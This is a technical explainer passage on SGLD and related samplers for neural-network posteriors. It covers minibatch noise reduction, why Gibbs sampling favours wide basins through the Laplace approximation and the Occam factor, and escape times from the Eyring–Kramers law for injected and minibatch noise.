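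People often start SGLD from a trained network and sample around it. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, ran it this way on image classifiers, with a constant learning rate and no burn-in, because the chain started at a local minimum. This is a sensible way to measure uncertainty around one solution, but it doesn't measure how much probability the other basins hold. Sommer and Rügamer's claim that sampling takes about as long as training has the same limit, since it assumes a good starting point.

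### Cancelling the minibatch noise

Control variates, the subject of *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2017), reduce minibatch noise by subtracting a quantity whose total is known. One first finds a reference point θ* close to the posterior mode, usually with SGD, as Fearnhead and colleagues describe. The gradient estimate then becomes

ĝ(θ) = ∇U₀(θ) − ∇U₀(θ*) + (N/n) Σ [∇Uᵢ(θ) − ∇Uᵢ(θ*)]

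Here U₀ is minus the log prior, Uᵢ is the loss on example i, and the sum runs over the minibatch. The full gradient is zero at the mode θ*, so the subtraction doesn't change the average of the gradient estimate. If the reference point is slightly off the mode, one adds back the full gradient there. When θ is near θ*, each example has almost the same gradient at both points, so most of the random error cancels.

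In the Gaussian problem that Vollmer and colleagues study, every example has the same curvature, so control variates cancel the minibatch noise completely. At ε = 0.01, the variance in the worked example would fall from 0.35 to 0.0133, leaving only the error from the finite step. In general some noise remains, and it grows with the distance from θ*. On Covertype, Brosse and colleagues found that gradient variance grew as N² for plain SGLD and as N with control variates. *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (2022) gives a similar theoretical result, that the minibatch noise vanishes in the limit of a large dataset while the injected noise remains.

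The preparation requires a run of SGD and one full pass to compute the gradients at θ*. Published step counts can omit this work. For example, the step counts in *Improved Guarantees for Langevin Monte Carlo with Average Smoothness* (2026) assume that the gradients at the reference point are already stored.

A fixed reference point θ* works poorly for neural networks. Once the chain has moved far from θ*, the gradients at the two points have little in common, and subtracting one from the other can double the variance. SVRG and SAGA, two methods from optimisation, update the reference as the chain moves. SVRG periodically recomputes the full gradient at a new reference point, while SAGA stores the most recent gradient of every example, which takes about 200 gigabytes for 50,000 examples and a million weights. Neither method helps the chain cross from one mode to another, and a fixed reference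 point makes the sampler accurate only near the mode that SGD found.

### Matching the noise to the landscape

Instead of cancelling the minibatch noise, one can count it as part of the noise that the sampler needs. Ahn, Korattikara and Welling (2012), in *Bayesian Posterior Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Fisher Scoring*, reduce the injected noise by the amount that the minibatches and the finite step already supply. For one weight, the injected variance changes from ε to

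ε − ε²h(N + n)/(4n)

In the worked example, this gives exactly the right variance of 0.01 for any step up to about 0.0004. At that limit, the influence of the starting point falls to 37 per cent in half a pass through the data instead of 50 passes. The injected noise is also zero there, so SGD alone would sample this posterior if it had the right learning rate.

Vollmer and colleagues propose a simpler correction that is accurate only for small steps. At ε = 0.00004, it reduces the excess variance in the worked example from 10 per cent to under half a per cent. At ε = 0.01, it would make the variance about six times worse than plain SGLD. They also found that, on 1,000 data points with batches of 10, the correction helped at small steps and hurt at large ones.

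Ahn and colleagues also address slow mixing in wide directions, using the kind of preconditioning matrix that Welling and Teh allowed for. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, a good matrix reduces the number of passes needed to mix in the wide direction from 5,000 to 50. A constant matrix leaves the target distribution unchanged, so it does not alter the preference for one mode over another.

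Ahn and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression that separates handwritten sevens from nines, using 10,000 images reduced to 50 features each. Its samples closely matched a long reference run even at the largest step size. But the method needs an estimate of the gradient covariance, which has 10¹² entries for a model with a million weights. A diagonal version uses only the gradient variance for each weight, but it no longer samples correctly at large steps. The method also assumes a nearly Gaussian posterior. Ahn and colleagues say that neural networks violate this assumption because different weights can compute the same function, so small steps are necessary again.

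Microcanonical Langevin methods, a newer family, move the particle at constant speed. The gradient only turns it, and small random kicks also change its direction. A very steep slope therefore cannot cause a huge jump, as it can in SGLD. In their basic form, these methods use exact gradients, because errors in the gradient disturb the energy balance they rely on.

Ohzeki (2015), in *Stochastic gradient method with accelerated stochastic dynamics*, adds a force to the Langevin equation at right angles to the gradient, which carries the chain around the contours of equal U. The stationary distribution stays the same, although probability now circulates instead of balancing between every pair of points. This speeds up movement around a basin but does not lower the barrier between basins.

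### Getting from one mode to another

Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, runs several chains at different temperatures. The hot chains cross barriers easily, the cold chain samples the posterior, and from time to time two chains swap positions. To keep every chain's target distribution correct, a swap between temperatures T₁ and T₂ goes ahead with probability

min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(U₁ − U₂)])

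where U₁ and U₂ are the summed losses at the two positions. With temperatures of 1 and 10, a hot chain that has found a place 10 units lower than the cold one always swaps. If it is 10 units higher, it swaps about once in 8,000 attempts.

In high dimensions, a hot chain nearly always has a much higher U than a cold one. For the Gaussian posterior with a million weights, U typically exceeds its minimum by about 500,000 at T = 1 and about 5 million at T = 10, so the two chains would never swap. Adding chains at closely spaced temperatures solves this, but covering the range from 1 to 10 would take about 1,600 chains. Real networks would need fewer because they have flat directions.

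Minibatches cause a second problem, because the swap rule needs U for the full dataset. If there are 50,000 examples whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimate of U from 100 of them has a standard error of about 2,500, while the swap depends on differences of a few units. The sampler must either compute the full loss for every attempted swap or correct the rule for the noise.

Cyclical step sizes, which Zhang and colleagues list among the ways to speed up SGLD, need only one chain. The step size repeatedly starts large, falls smoothly almost to zero and jumps back up. While the steps are large, the chain behaves like SGD and can leave its basin. Once the steps are small, it samples the basin it has reached, and the user keeps only those samples.

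SGLD with a cyclical step size collects samples from several modes in one run, which can improve the averaged prediction. But every cycle contributes the same number of samples, so the number from each mode depends on where the large steps happened to lead. If one basin holds 99 per cent of the posterior probability and a run of five cycles visits it once, that basin supplies only a fifth of the samples.

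## Why does posterior sampling favour wide modes?

Once a sampler has mixed, it spends time in each basin in proportion to the basin's posterior probability, which depends on the depth and curvature of the minimum.

### The mass of a basin

Under the Gibbs distribution, the probability that a draw lands in a given basin is

P(basin) = (1/Z) ∫ exp(−U(θ)/T) dθ

The integral runs over the basin, and Z is the unknown constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. To evaluate the integral, replace U near the minimum by a bowl. Let U₀ be the value of U at the bottom, h₁ to h_d the eigenvalues of the Hessian H there, and sᵢ the distance from the bottom along the i-th eigenvector. Then

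U ≈ U₀ + ½ (h₁s₁² + … + h_d s_d²)

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the integral splits into d separate integrals, one per direction. Each is the area under the bell curve exp(−hs²/2T), which equals √(2πT/h). Multiplying these areas gives the mass of the basin, apart from the constant 1/Z:

mass ≈ exp(−U₀/T) (2πT)^(d/2) / √det H

Here det H, the determinant, is the product of the eigenvalues. Statisticians call this formula the Laplace approximation. In a comparison of two basins A and B, the constants cancel:

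odds of A to B = exp((U_B − U_A)/T) × √(det H_B / det H_A)

The exponential compares depths and the square root compares widths. Physicists call the two sides energy and entropy. Taking −T times the logarithm of the mass gives the free energy,

F = U₀ − T S, with S = −½ (log h₁ + … + log h_d) + a constant

where U₀ is the energy and S the entropy, which is larger for a wider minimum. The basin with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, apply this vocabulary to neural networks.

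Width here is measured by the determinant, which is the product of the curvatures, so a minimum with curvatures of 100 and 0.01 holds exactly as much mass as one with curvatures of 1 and 1. Many papers instead measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue or by the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. By either measure the first minimum is at least fifty times sharper, yet posterior sampling favours neither minimum.

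### A wide well and a narrow well

Suppose the posterior over a single weight has two well-separated modes of equal depth, a wide one with curvature 1 and a narrow one with curvature 100. At T = 1, the wide mode is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the narrow mode has standard deviation 0.1. The odds in favour of the wide mode are √(100/1) = 10 to 1, so in the long run the chain spends 91 per cent of its time in the wide basin.

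The two basins hold similar amounts of probability near their minima. The interval within 0.1 of the wide basin's minimum holds 7.2 per cent of the total, and an interval of the same width around the narrow basin's minimum holds 6.2 per cent. Nearly all of the wide mode's extra probability lies further out, where U is still low in the wide basin but already high in the narrow one.

Samples from the wide mode do not fit the training data better than samples from the narrow one. In a quadratic bowl, U averages T/2 per weight above its minimum, whatever the curvature, because the chain stays closer to the bottom when the bowl is steeper.

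The narrow mode holds more probability than the wide one only if it is deeper by more than T ln 10, or about 2.3T. At T = 1, a difference of 2.3 in U makes the posterior density about ten times as high at the bottom of the narrow mode as at the bottom of the wide one, which offsets the tenfold difference in width.

The temperature affects the odds only when the wells differ in depth. The table gives the odds for the same two wells, first with equal depths and then with the narrow well deeper by 1 unit of U.

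| Temperature T | Odds of wide to narrow, equal depth | Odds of wide to narrow, narrow well deeper by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 0.43 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 2,200 |

Cooling therefore removes the preference for width unless the two minima are exactly equally deep. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (2021) states that, in general, as the temperature goes to zero, the probability that U exceeds its global minimum by any fixed amount vanishes. Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues (2026) prove in *A variational framework for modal estimation* that, in this limit, each minimum tied for the lowest value keeps a share of the probability proportional to 1/√det H, so wider ones still get more. Their result requires the function to be smooth and every tied minimum to have positive curvature in all directions. Exact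 ties are rare in practice, except between copies of the same network with reordered hidden units, and those copies have the same curvature.

### A thousand weights

Small differences in curvature multiply in high dimensions. Suppose a model with 1,000 weights has two equally deep minima, one of which is 10 per cent more sharply curved in every direction. Slices through the two would look almost the same, but the odds in favour of the wider one are 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1.

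But a modest difference in depth cancels these odds. The logarithm of 5 × 10²⁰ is about 48, so the sharper minimum holds as much mass as the wider one if its summed loss is lower by 48T. With 50,000 training examples and T = 1, that is a difference of 0.001 in the mean loss. Training the same network with two different random seeds can easily produce a larger difference.

More data weakens the preference for wide modes in the same way as cooling. As N grows, the gap in U between two minima grows in proportion, but both Hessians grow by the same factor, so the ratio of their determinants does not change. With 500,000 examples instead of 50,000, the same 10 per cent difference in curvature would offset only 0.0001 of mean loss. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues make this explicit by dividing the free energy by the number of examples, so that the number of weights per example takes the place of the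 temperature. With 50,000 examples that ratio is 0.02, and multiplying it by the entropy difference of 0.048 per weight gives the 0.001 of mean loss. They conclude that wide but shallow minima can hold most of the posterior when data are scarce relative to the number of weights.

A network with a million weights and 50,000 examples has 20 weights per example. If one minimum were 10 per cent sharper than another in all million directions, the flatter one could have a mean loss almost 1 higher and still hold as much posterior mass. The effect is much smaller in real networks because the data constrain only some directions. In the others, the curvature of U comes from the prior alone and is the same in every basin, so those directions don't affect the odds between basins. The strength of the preference for wide modes therefore depends on the number of directions the data constrain, relative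 to N/T.

### Where the quadratic approximation fails

The integral over the basin is exact, but the determinant formula approximates the loss as quadratic. *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2024) shows that, for well-behaved functions, the corrections to this approximation are powers of d²/N, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of examples. A worked example with a fourth-power loss has corrections of exactly that order. The formula is therefore safe when d is well below √N, which for 50,000 examples means far fewer than 224 weights.

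In the example with 1,000 weights, d²/N is 20. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, extend the analysis to such cases by correcting the logarithm of the integral. The successive corrections are of order d²/N, d³/N² and d⁴/N³, or 20, 0.4 and 0.008 here. The odds of 5 × 10²⁰ have a natural logarithm of 48, so an omitted term of size 20 could change them by a factor of several hundred million, though any part of the correction that the two minima share would cancel. The odds probably still favour the same minimum, but their size is unreliable.

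Their expansion needs d/N to be small, which it is not in large neural networks. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the Gaussian approximation predicts a typical excess in U of about 500,000, or an extra loss of 10 per example, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Such draws would lie far outside the region where the loss is approximately quadratic, which contradicts the approximation's own assumption.

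The formula can also go wrong with a single weight. Suppose a basin has curvature 1 except for a tiny dimple at the bottom, 0.1 deep and with a curvature of 10,000. The Hessian at the lowest point reflects only the dimple, so the formula gives the basin about a hundredth of its true mass. If an eigenvalue is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the volume has to be measured another way.

The probability of sampling a wide or narrow basin also depends on how many of each there are. In the two-well example, twenty narrow wells would together hold twice the probability of the one wide well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, make the same point about neural networks. A minimum twice as flat in every direction has 2^d times the volume, yet individual minima can be small if there are many of them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026),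 a review, reports that networks with discrete weights can have rugged landscapes with many isolated solutions. Physicists who study these networks use local entropy, which measures the volume of good weights near a given point, to distinguish one large region from many scattered small ones. A posterior sampler instead favours whichever kind of solution has the larger total mass, so a typical sample need not be wide even if the sampler prefers the wider of two basins.

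### The Occam factor

Bayesian statisticians used the same integral to compare models long before anyone applied it to minima. A model's evidence is the probability it gives the training data, averaged over the weights its prior allows. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991) approximates the evidence for a neural network as the likelihood of the best fit times an Occam factor, a number below 1 that penalises models whose weights need fine tuning. For one weight, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the prior allows values across a range of 10 and the data narrow this to a range of 0.1, the factor is 0.01.

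The textbook chapter MacKay (2003), *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, shows the same counting without calculus, using a number puzzle. The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits the rule "add 4", but it also fits a cubic rule that replaces each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. Suppose the simple theory allows any whole-number start and step between −50 and 50. Then about one in 10,000 of its settings produces the sequence, compared with only about 2.5 in a trillion of the cubic theory's settings. Both theories fit perfectly, but the evidence favours the simple one by forty million to one because a much larger fraction of its settings fit.

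Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, brought this argument to the minima of a single network. With a weight decay constant c, the prior has a standard deviation of 1/√c in every direction, and at T = 1 the posterior has a standard deviation of about 1/√h in a direction with curvature h. Their approximate evidence is

evidence ≈ exp(−U₀) × √(c/h₁) × … × √(c/h_d)

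where U₀ leaves out the normalising constant of the prior. The product of square roots is the Occam factor. With c = 1, a direction of curvature 100 contributes a factor of 0.1. Away from an exact minimum some eigenvalues fall below c, and would contribute factors above 1. Smith and Le leave these out, since data cannot make the plausible range wider than the prior.

An appendix to their paper connects the evidence to sampling. Smith and Le define the evidence for a minimum as the integral of exp(−U) over its basin. At T = 1, the chance of finding a Langevin chain in a basin is proportional to the same integral, and therefore to the evidence for its minimum. This result is exact and does not rely on the quadratic approximation, but it requires an infinitely long run, very small steps and noise of equal strength in every direction. The paper also argues that minibatch noise has a similar effect,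 and supports this with experiments on batch size.

### Does more evidence mean lower test error?

Smith and Le also say that their result explains why a single posterior sample often has lower test error than the minimum of the loss. This explanation requires the further premise that minima with more evidence predict better. It also leaves out that a sample usually lies above the bottom of its basin and so fits the training data less well. It cannot apply to a loss with only one minimum, because there is then no choice of basin.

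Smith and Le tested the premise on logistic regression with 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. The model had 785 parameters, nearly one per image, and could fit the labels perfectly even when they were random. They compared its evidence with that of a null model that gives every label a probability of one half. With random labels, the null model had more evidence at every strength of weight decay. With the true labels, the trained model had more evidence over a range of strengths, and its evidence was highest at the strength that gave the lowest test loss. These results strongly support evidence as a predictor of test loss. But logistic regression has only one minimum for each strength of weight decay, so the experiment compared different priors, not different minima of one loss.

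MacKay had found something similar when he compared a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The evidence correlated very closely with test error, but much less closely when he forced all weights to decay at the same rate, as is usual in weight decay. He also noted that nobody had established a theoretical link between evidence and generalisation.

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues compared different minima of the same loss by training a network with 1,320 weights 50 times from random starting points. The network learned to tell airplanes from cars using 500 small images. Every run fitted the training set perfectly, so the solutions differed in width but not in how well they fitted it. Wider solutions, as measured by entropy, tended to have lower test error. However, about a tenth of the Hessian's eigenvalues were slightly negative, and the entropy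 calculation discarded these along with the small positive ones. The result therefore describes width only in the sharper directions.

Computing a full Hessian is impractical for larger networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimated the volume around a trained network directly, by moving away from it in random directions until its predictions changed by more than a set amount. Overfitted networks had smaller volumes than networks that generalised well.

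Fan and colleagues used a similar method and found an exception. They trained one network on all 60,000 images of the MNIST digits, another on 10 per cent of them and a third on 1 per cent, and compared the three on the smallest set of 600 images. All three fitted those images, but the network trained only on them had by far the largest volume and the worst test accuracy. A perfect posterior sampler given only those 600 images would therefore almost never return the weights that generalise best, because they are much too rare. The estimates understate the volumes because they count only the points that a straight line from the minimum can reach, but the differences were very large. When the extra training images had wrong labels, the resulting minima had small volumes and generalised poorly. Width therefore separates good minima from overfitted ones on a given dataset, but the best minima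 can be narrow.

### Density at a point and mass in a basin

Some researchers deny that SGLD prefers wide minima. In *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write that the distribution SGLD targets is "largely indifferent to landscape geometry", which is why they modify the algorithm so that its target explicitly penalises curvature. Smith and Le, by contrast, say that posterior samples are biased towards minima with large evidence, which depends on both depth and width. Both statements describe the same formula, exp(−U/T).

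Distinguishing density from mass resolves most of the disagreement. The density at a point depends only on U at that point. In the two-well example, the bottoms of the wide and narrow wells have the same density, and Bruno and colleagues are right that curvature does not affect it. The mass of a basin is the density summed over all its points, and the wide basin has ten times as many points with low U. A chain spends time in each basin in proportion to its mass, so it spends more time in the wide one.

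For sampling, the relevant quantity is probability mass. MacKay notes that the peak of a posterior has no fundamental status, because its location depends on the coordinates used to describe the model. For example, replacing a positive weight by its logarithm shifts the highest point of the density to a different model but leaves the probability of any given set of models unchanged. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives the same integral for an idealised version of SGD and finds that, in the quadratic approximation, a basin's mass depends on curvature only through the Hessian.

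There is still disagreement about the size of the preference. Bruno and colleagues treat SGLD mainly as an optimiser and point out that its target concentrates on the global minimisers as β increases. At β = 50,000, which gives the true posterior for 50,000 examples, a 10 per cent difference in curvature across 1,000 directions offsets a difference of 0.001 in mean loss. At β = 100 million it offsets less than 0.000001, so "largely indifferent" is a fair description of the target for practical purposes. Their own target also defines width differently, penalising the trace of the Hessian. It would strongly prefer the minimum with curvatures of 1 and 1 to the one with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, while SGLD has no preference between them.

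### What the injected noise does

The preference for wide modes comes from the distribution exp(−U/T), so any method that samples this distribution correctly has it. MALA and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would give the two wells the same 10 to 1 odds as SGLD. The injected noise lets the chain reach this distribution, but it is equally strong everywhere, so it does not push the weights towards wide regions.

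A chain that moves between two basins must cross from the first to the second as often as it crosses back. Odds of 10 to 1 therefore mean that an average stay in the wide basin lasts ten times as long as one in the narrow basin, for example 10,000 steps against 1,000. The height of the barrier does not affect this ratio, but it does affect how long the stays last. If the barrier were higher by 10T, both would last about 22,000 times longer. An average stay in the narrow basin would then last about 22 million steps, and a chain that started there and ran for a million steps would probably never reach the wide one. Scherlis and Belrose have the same reservation about neural networks. They accept that SGLD in principle samples solutions according to the volume they occupy, but only after "unrealistically long mixing times".

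## How fast does noise leave narrow modes, and is minibatch noise different?

A chain benefits from the preference for wide modes only if it can leave a narrow one. When noise is equally strong in all directions, a formula that Eyring proposed in 1935 and Kramers in 1940 gives the average escape time. Minibatch noise behaves differently because its strength depends on the curvature of the loss and the current weights.

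### The Eyring–Kramers law

A ridge separates two neighbouring basins, and the easiest way across is the saddle, the lowest point of the ridge, where U falls in one direction and rises in all the others. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for a particle that follows dθ = −∇U dt + √(2T) dW. Its mean time to travel from one minimum to the other is approximately

(2π/|μ|) × √(|det H_saddle| / det H_min) × exp(ΔU/T)

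ΔU is the barrier, the height of the saddle above the starting minimum. H_min and H_saddle are the Hessians of U at the two points, and μ is the single negative eigenvalue of H_saddle.

If we divide a run into stretches of equal length, the particle has the same small chance in each stretch, roughly exp(−ΔU/T), of receiving a series of kicks that carries it to the top of the barrier, so it needs about exp(ΔU/T) stretches to escape. Because the stretches are nearly independent, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, and 37 per cent of runs stay longer than the mean.

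The determinants reflect the balance of crossings described earlier: the less mass a basin holds, the sooner the chain leaves it.

Suppose a single weight has a barrier of 5T and a curvature of −1 at the saddle. The mean escape time is (2π/10) × e⁵, or about 93 time units, from a minimum with curvature 100, and 932 from a minimum with curvature 1. A step of size 0.01 covers 0.005 time units, so these escapes take about 19,000 and 190,000 steps. The 10 to 1 ratio necessarily equals the equilibrium odds between the two wells.

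With a barrier of 50T the two times become 3 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²² units. A computer that takes a million such steps per second would need about 20 billion years to leave the narrow basin. Yet with 50,000 examples and T = 1, a barrier of 50T is a rise of only 0.001 in the mean loss, which is tiny on the scale of ordinary training. A chain facing such a barrier samples only the basin it started in. Wide basins still have an advantage, because more random starting points fall in them. In simulations from the forum post *degeneracies are sticky for sgd*, more runs ended in the broader of two basins for this reason, though none crossed into it from the other.

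In high dimensions the determinants can matter as much as the barrier. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights, if the two equally deep minima lie on either side of one saddle, the chain leaves the sharper one 5 × 10²⁰ times sooner. Berglund notes that a broad saddle, with low curvature in the directions where U rises, also shortens the transition.

The formula, first proved in full in 2004, describes the limit of weak noise, so it is only a rough guide at a barrier of 5T. It gives the mean time to reach the other minimum. *Path integral derivation and numerical computation of large deviation prefactors* (2021) shows that the mean time to leave the basin is half as long, because a particle at the saddle falls back about half the time. If a Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, its determinant vanishes, and *The Eyring-Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (2008) notes that higher-order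 terms in U then determine the time. When several saddles lead out of a basin, their escape rates add, so ten equal exits cut the time by a factor of ten.

In neural networks, a chain may also be able to go around the ridge. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes evidence that curved paths of nearly constant low loss connect minima found by separate training runs, even where the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. A chain can follow such a path without climbing, but covering a distance s by a random walk with injected noise takes about s²/ε steps. For a distance of 1 at the step size of 0.000004 from the notation table, that is 250,000 steps, or 500 passes over the data with minibatches of 100.

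### Why minibatch noise follows the curvature

Suppose a model with one weight w predicts y as wx, and its loss on each example is ½(wx − y)². The gradient on that example is (wx − y)x and the second derivative is x². If the prediction errors at the best value of w have variance σ² and are unrelated to x, the gradients there have variance σ² times the average of x². The curvature of the mean loss is the average of x², so the variance of the minibatch noise is proportional to the curvature, and larger inputs increase both.

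In the same example, the noise depends on the weights because it grows with the model's errors. At weights that fit every training example exactly, σ² is zero and the noise vanishes, although the curvature is unchanged.

A general version of this relation holds for models that output probabilities. If the predicted probabilities match the data, the covariance of the per-example gradients at a minimum equals the Hessian H of the mean loss, so the noise in a minibatch gradient has covariance of about H/n. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, compared the two matrices entry by entry for a three-layer network trained on the MNIST digits. The correlation reached 0.999 in trained networks, and the relation held approximately even in untrained ones. This is strong evidence for a small network, but no theorem guarantees that the relation holds for trained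 networks in general. The exact equality should fail for networks that fit their training data perfectly, since their noise shrinks faster than their curvature.

### The cloud that SGD forms around one minimum

SGD with a constant learning rate approaches a minimum and then keeps moving around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) proposed using the distribution of these iterates to approximate the posterior, without injecting any noise.

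Their analysis rests on four assumptions:

1. The minibatch noise is Gaussian.
2. Its covariance is constant throughout the region that the cloud covers.
3. The steps are small enough for a continuous equation to describe them.
4. The loss in this region is a quadratic bowl, curved upwards in every direction.

Let η be the everyday learning rate, A the Hessian of the mean loss and C the covariance of the per-example gradients. Under these assumptions the cloud is Gaussian, and its covariance Σ satisfies

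ΣA + AΣ = (η/n) C

If C equals A, the solution gives SGD a variance of η/(2n) in every direction. The posterior instead has a variance of 1/(Na) in a direction with curvature a, so it is wider in flat directions than in steep ones.

Mandt and colleagues derive the constant learning rate that makes the cloud as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions:

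η* = (2n/N) × d / trace(C)

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the gradient-noise covariance C equals the Hessian A. With N = 50,000 training examples and minibatches of n = 100, the best single learning rate, η*, is about 0.008. At that rate, the variance of the iterates is twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and a fiftieth of it in the flat one. The iterates therefore miss most of the posterior uncertainty, which lies in the flat direction.

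Replacing the learning rate with the matrix (2n/N)C⁻¹ gives exactly the right posterior under the four assumptions, but for a model with a million weights this matrix would again have 10¹² entries. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one, changes the size of the cloud but not its shape. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, Mandt and colleagues measured a covariance that closely matched the predicted one.

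These results describe a single basin. Mandt and colleagues assume that the chain stays there because exit times grow exponentially with barrier height. Constant-rate SGD can therefore roughly approximate the posterior around one mode, but these results don't explain which mode it ends up in.

### How minibatch noise leaves a basin

Xie and colleagues derived an escape time for SGD by the method that leads to the Eyring–Kramers law, but with noise proportional to the curvature. For a barrier of ΔL in the mean loss, the mean escape time is

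(2π/|μ|) × exp[ (2nΔL/η) × (s/a + (1 − s)/|μ|) ]

Here a is the curvature of the mean loss at the minimum along the direction of escape, and μ is now the negative eigenvalue of the mean loss at the saddle. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the path. The curvature of the minimum has moved into the exponent because, near the minimum, minibatch noise acts like a temperature of ηa/(2n), which is higher for sharper minima.

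With a learning rate of 0.1, minibatches of 100, a barrier of 0.01 in the mean loss, μ = −1 and s = ½, the exponent is 20 for a minimum with curvature 1 and 11 for one with curvature 10. SGD leaves the sharper minimum about 8,100 times sooner. With injected noise alone, the same increase in the minimum's curvature would shorten the stay by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2.

Xie and colleagues summarise this as SGD favouring flat minima "exponentially more" than sharp ones, and noise of equal strength in every direction only "polynomially more". This is correct for curvature in the escape direction, but SGD doesn't always have the stronger preference, because the Eyring–Kramers formula includes the curvature in every direction. If one minimum is 10 per cent sharper than another in all of 1,000 directions, injected noise favours the flatter one by a factor of 5 × 10²⁰, as before. SGD favours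 it by a factor of only 2.5, because the exponent in the SGD formula falls from 20 to 19.1.

SGD's more important advantage may be speed. At T = 1 with 50,000 examples, a barrier of 0.01 in the mean loss is 500T, which SGLD with negligible minibatch noise would never cross in practice. With the same barrier, SGD leaves the minimum with curvature 10 after about 4 million steps. In directions of curvature 1, its temperature is 25 times the posterior's, the value of α found earlier for these settings. An SGLD run with an ordinary learning rate has the same minibatch noise, so when it escapes a narrow basin, that noise is probably the cause.

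The derivation assumes that the chain settles into a local equilibrium before it leaves, that the noise is weak, that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, and that the link between noise and curvature holds in both places. Experiments tested the resulting formula on a ten-dimensional function with many minima and on networks with two layers of width 10, trained on four small datasets. The experiments estimated the escape rate in each setting from 100 simulated escapes. The logarithm of the rate varied with batch size, learning rate and sharpness as predicted, with a correlation above 0.99 on the test function.

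Xie and colleagues' test of sharpness is weaker than it looks because they never compared a sharp and a flat minimum within one landscape. They sharpened minima by replacing the loss f(θ) with f(√k θ), which multiplies every curvature by k and leaves the barrier height unchanged. For SGD, this is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by k, provided the starting point is rescaled too. For injected noise, it only speeds up the dynamics by a factor of k, which produces the proportional increase in escape rate that they observed. The experiments do support the formula's dependence on the learning rate.

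### The noise scale

In the escape formula, the learning rate and the batch size appear only through their ratio. Smith and Le reached the same ratio by a different route. They wrote SGD as a continuous equation on the summed loss and matched the variance of a single update, which gives a noise scale of

g = ε(N/B − 1) ≈ εN/B

Here ε is the learning rate, written η above, and B is the batch size. With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 100 and 50,000 training examples, g is about 50. If the covariance of the per-example gradients were the identity matrix everywhere, SGD would be Langevin dynamics at a temperature of g/2, or 25.

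Smith and Le argue that the gradient drives the weights towards deep minima and the noise drives them towards broad ones, so test accuracy should be best at an intermediate noise scale. They tested this on a network with 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images with a learning rate of 1 and no weight decay. After about a thousand updates, batches of 30 gave clearly better test accuracy than the full batch of 1,000. With batches smaller than about 10, the network could not train at all, and test accuracy had a clear peak at an intermediate batch size.

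The experiments agreed well with the scaling predictions. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000 images. It also grew as 1/(1 − m), where m is the momentum coefficient. In linear models, Smith and Le found no difference between small and large batches, as expected when the loss has a single minimum.

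The advantage of small batches shrank considerably when Smith and Le added weight decay (L2 regularisation) with a coefficient of 0.1. Full-batch training took longer to converge than small-batch training but reached similar performance. Its test accuracy was slightly lower than that of small batches without the penalty, and its test loss was also lower. In this network, an explicit penalty replaced much of the benefit of the noise. Smith and Le did not measure the width of the network's minima, so these experiments show that the noise scale matters but don't show that width is the reason.

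Later work on larger models raises the same doubt. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Vyas and colleagues that trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh data at every step. Runs that switched from high to low noise partway reached the same solutions as runs with low noise throughout, so the extra noise did not select a different basin in that regime.

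Corlouer and colleagues study networks that only multiply matrices, for which they can calculate the noise exactly. These networks learn the components of their task one at a time, from largest to smallest. Minibatch noise changes how long each stage takes but not their order. The noise along each component peaks shortly before the network has fully learned that component. If the training labels contain no random errors, the noise then decays to zero, and SGD ends at the same point as noiseless gradient descent. If the labels do contain errors, the final distribution is approximately a Gibbs distribution.

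### Is the noise Gaussian?

All these formulas treat minibatch noise as Gaussian. Simsekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are far more common than under a Gaussian. If so, the weights could clear a barrier in one jump, and the escape time would no longer grow exponentially with the barrier's height.

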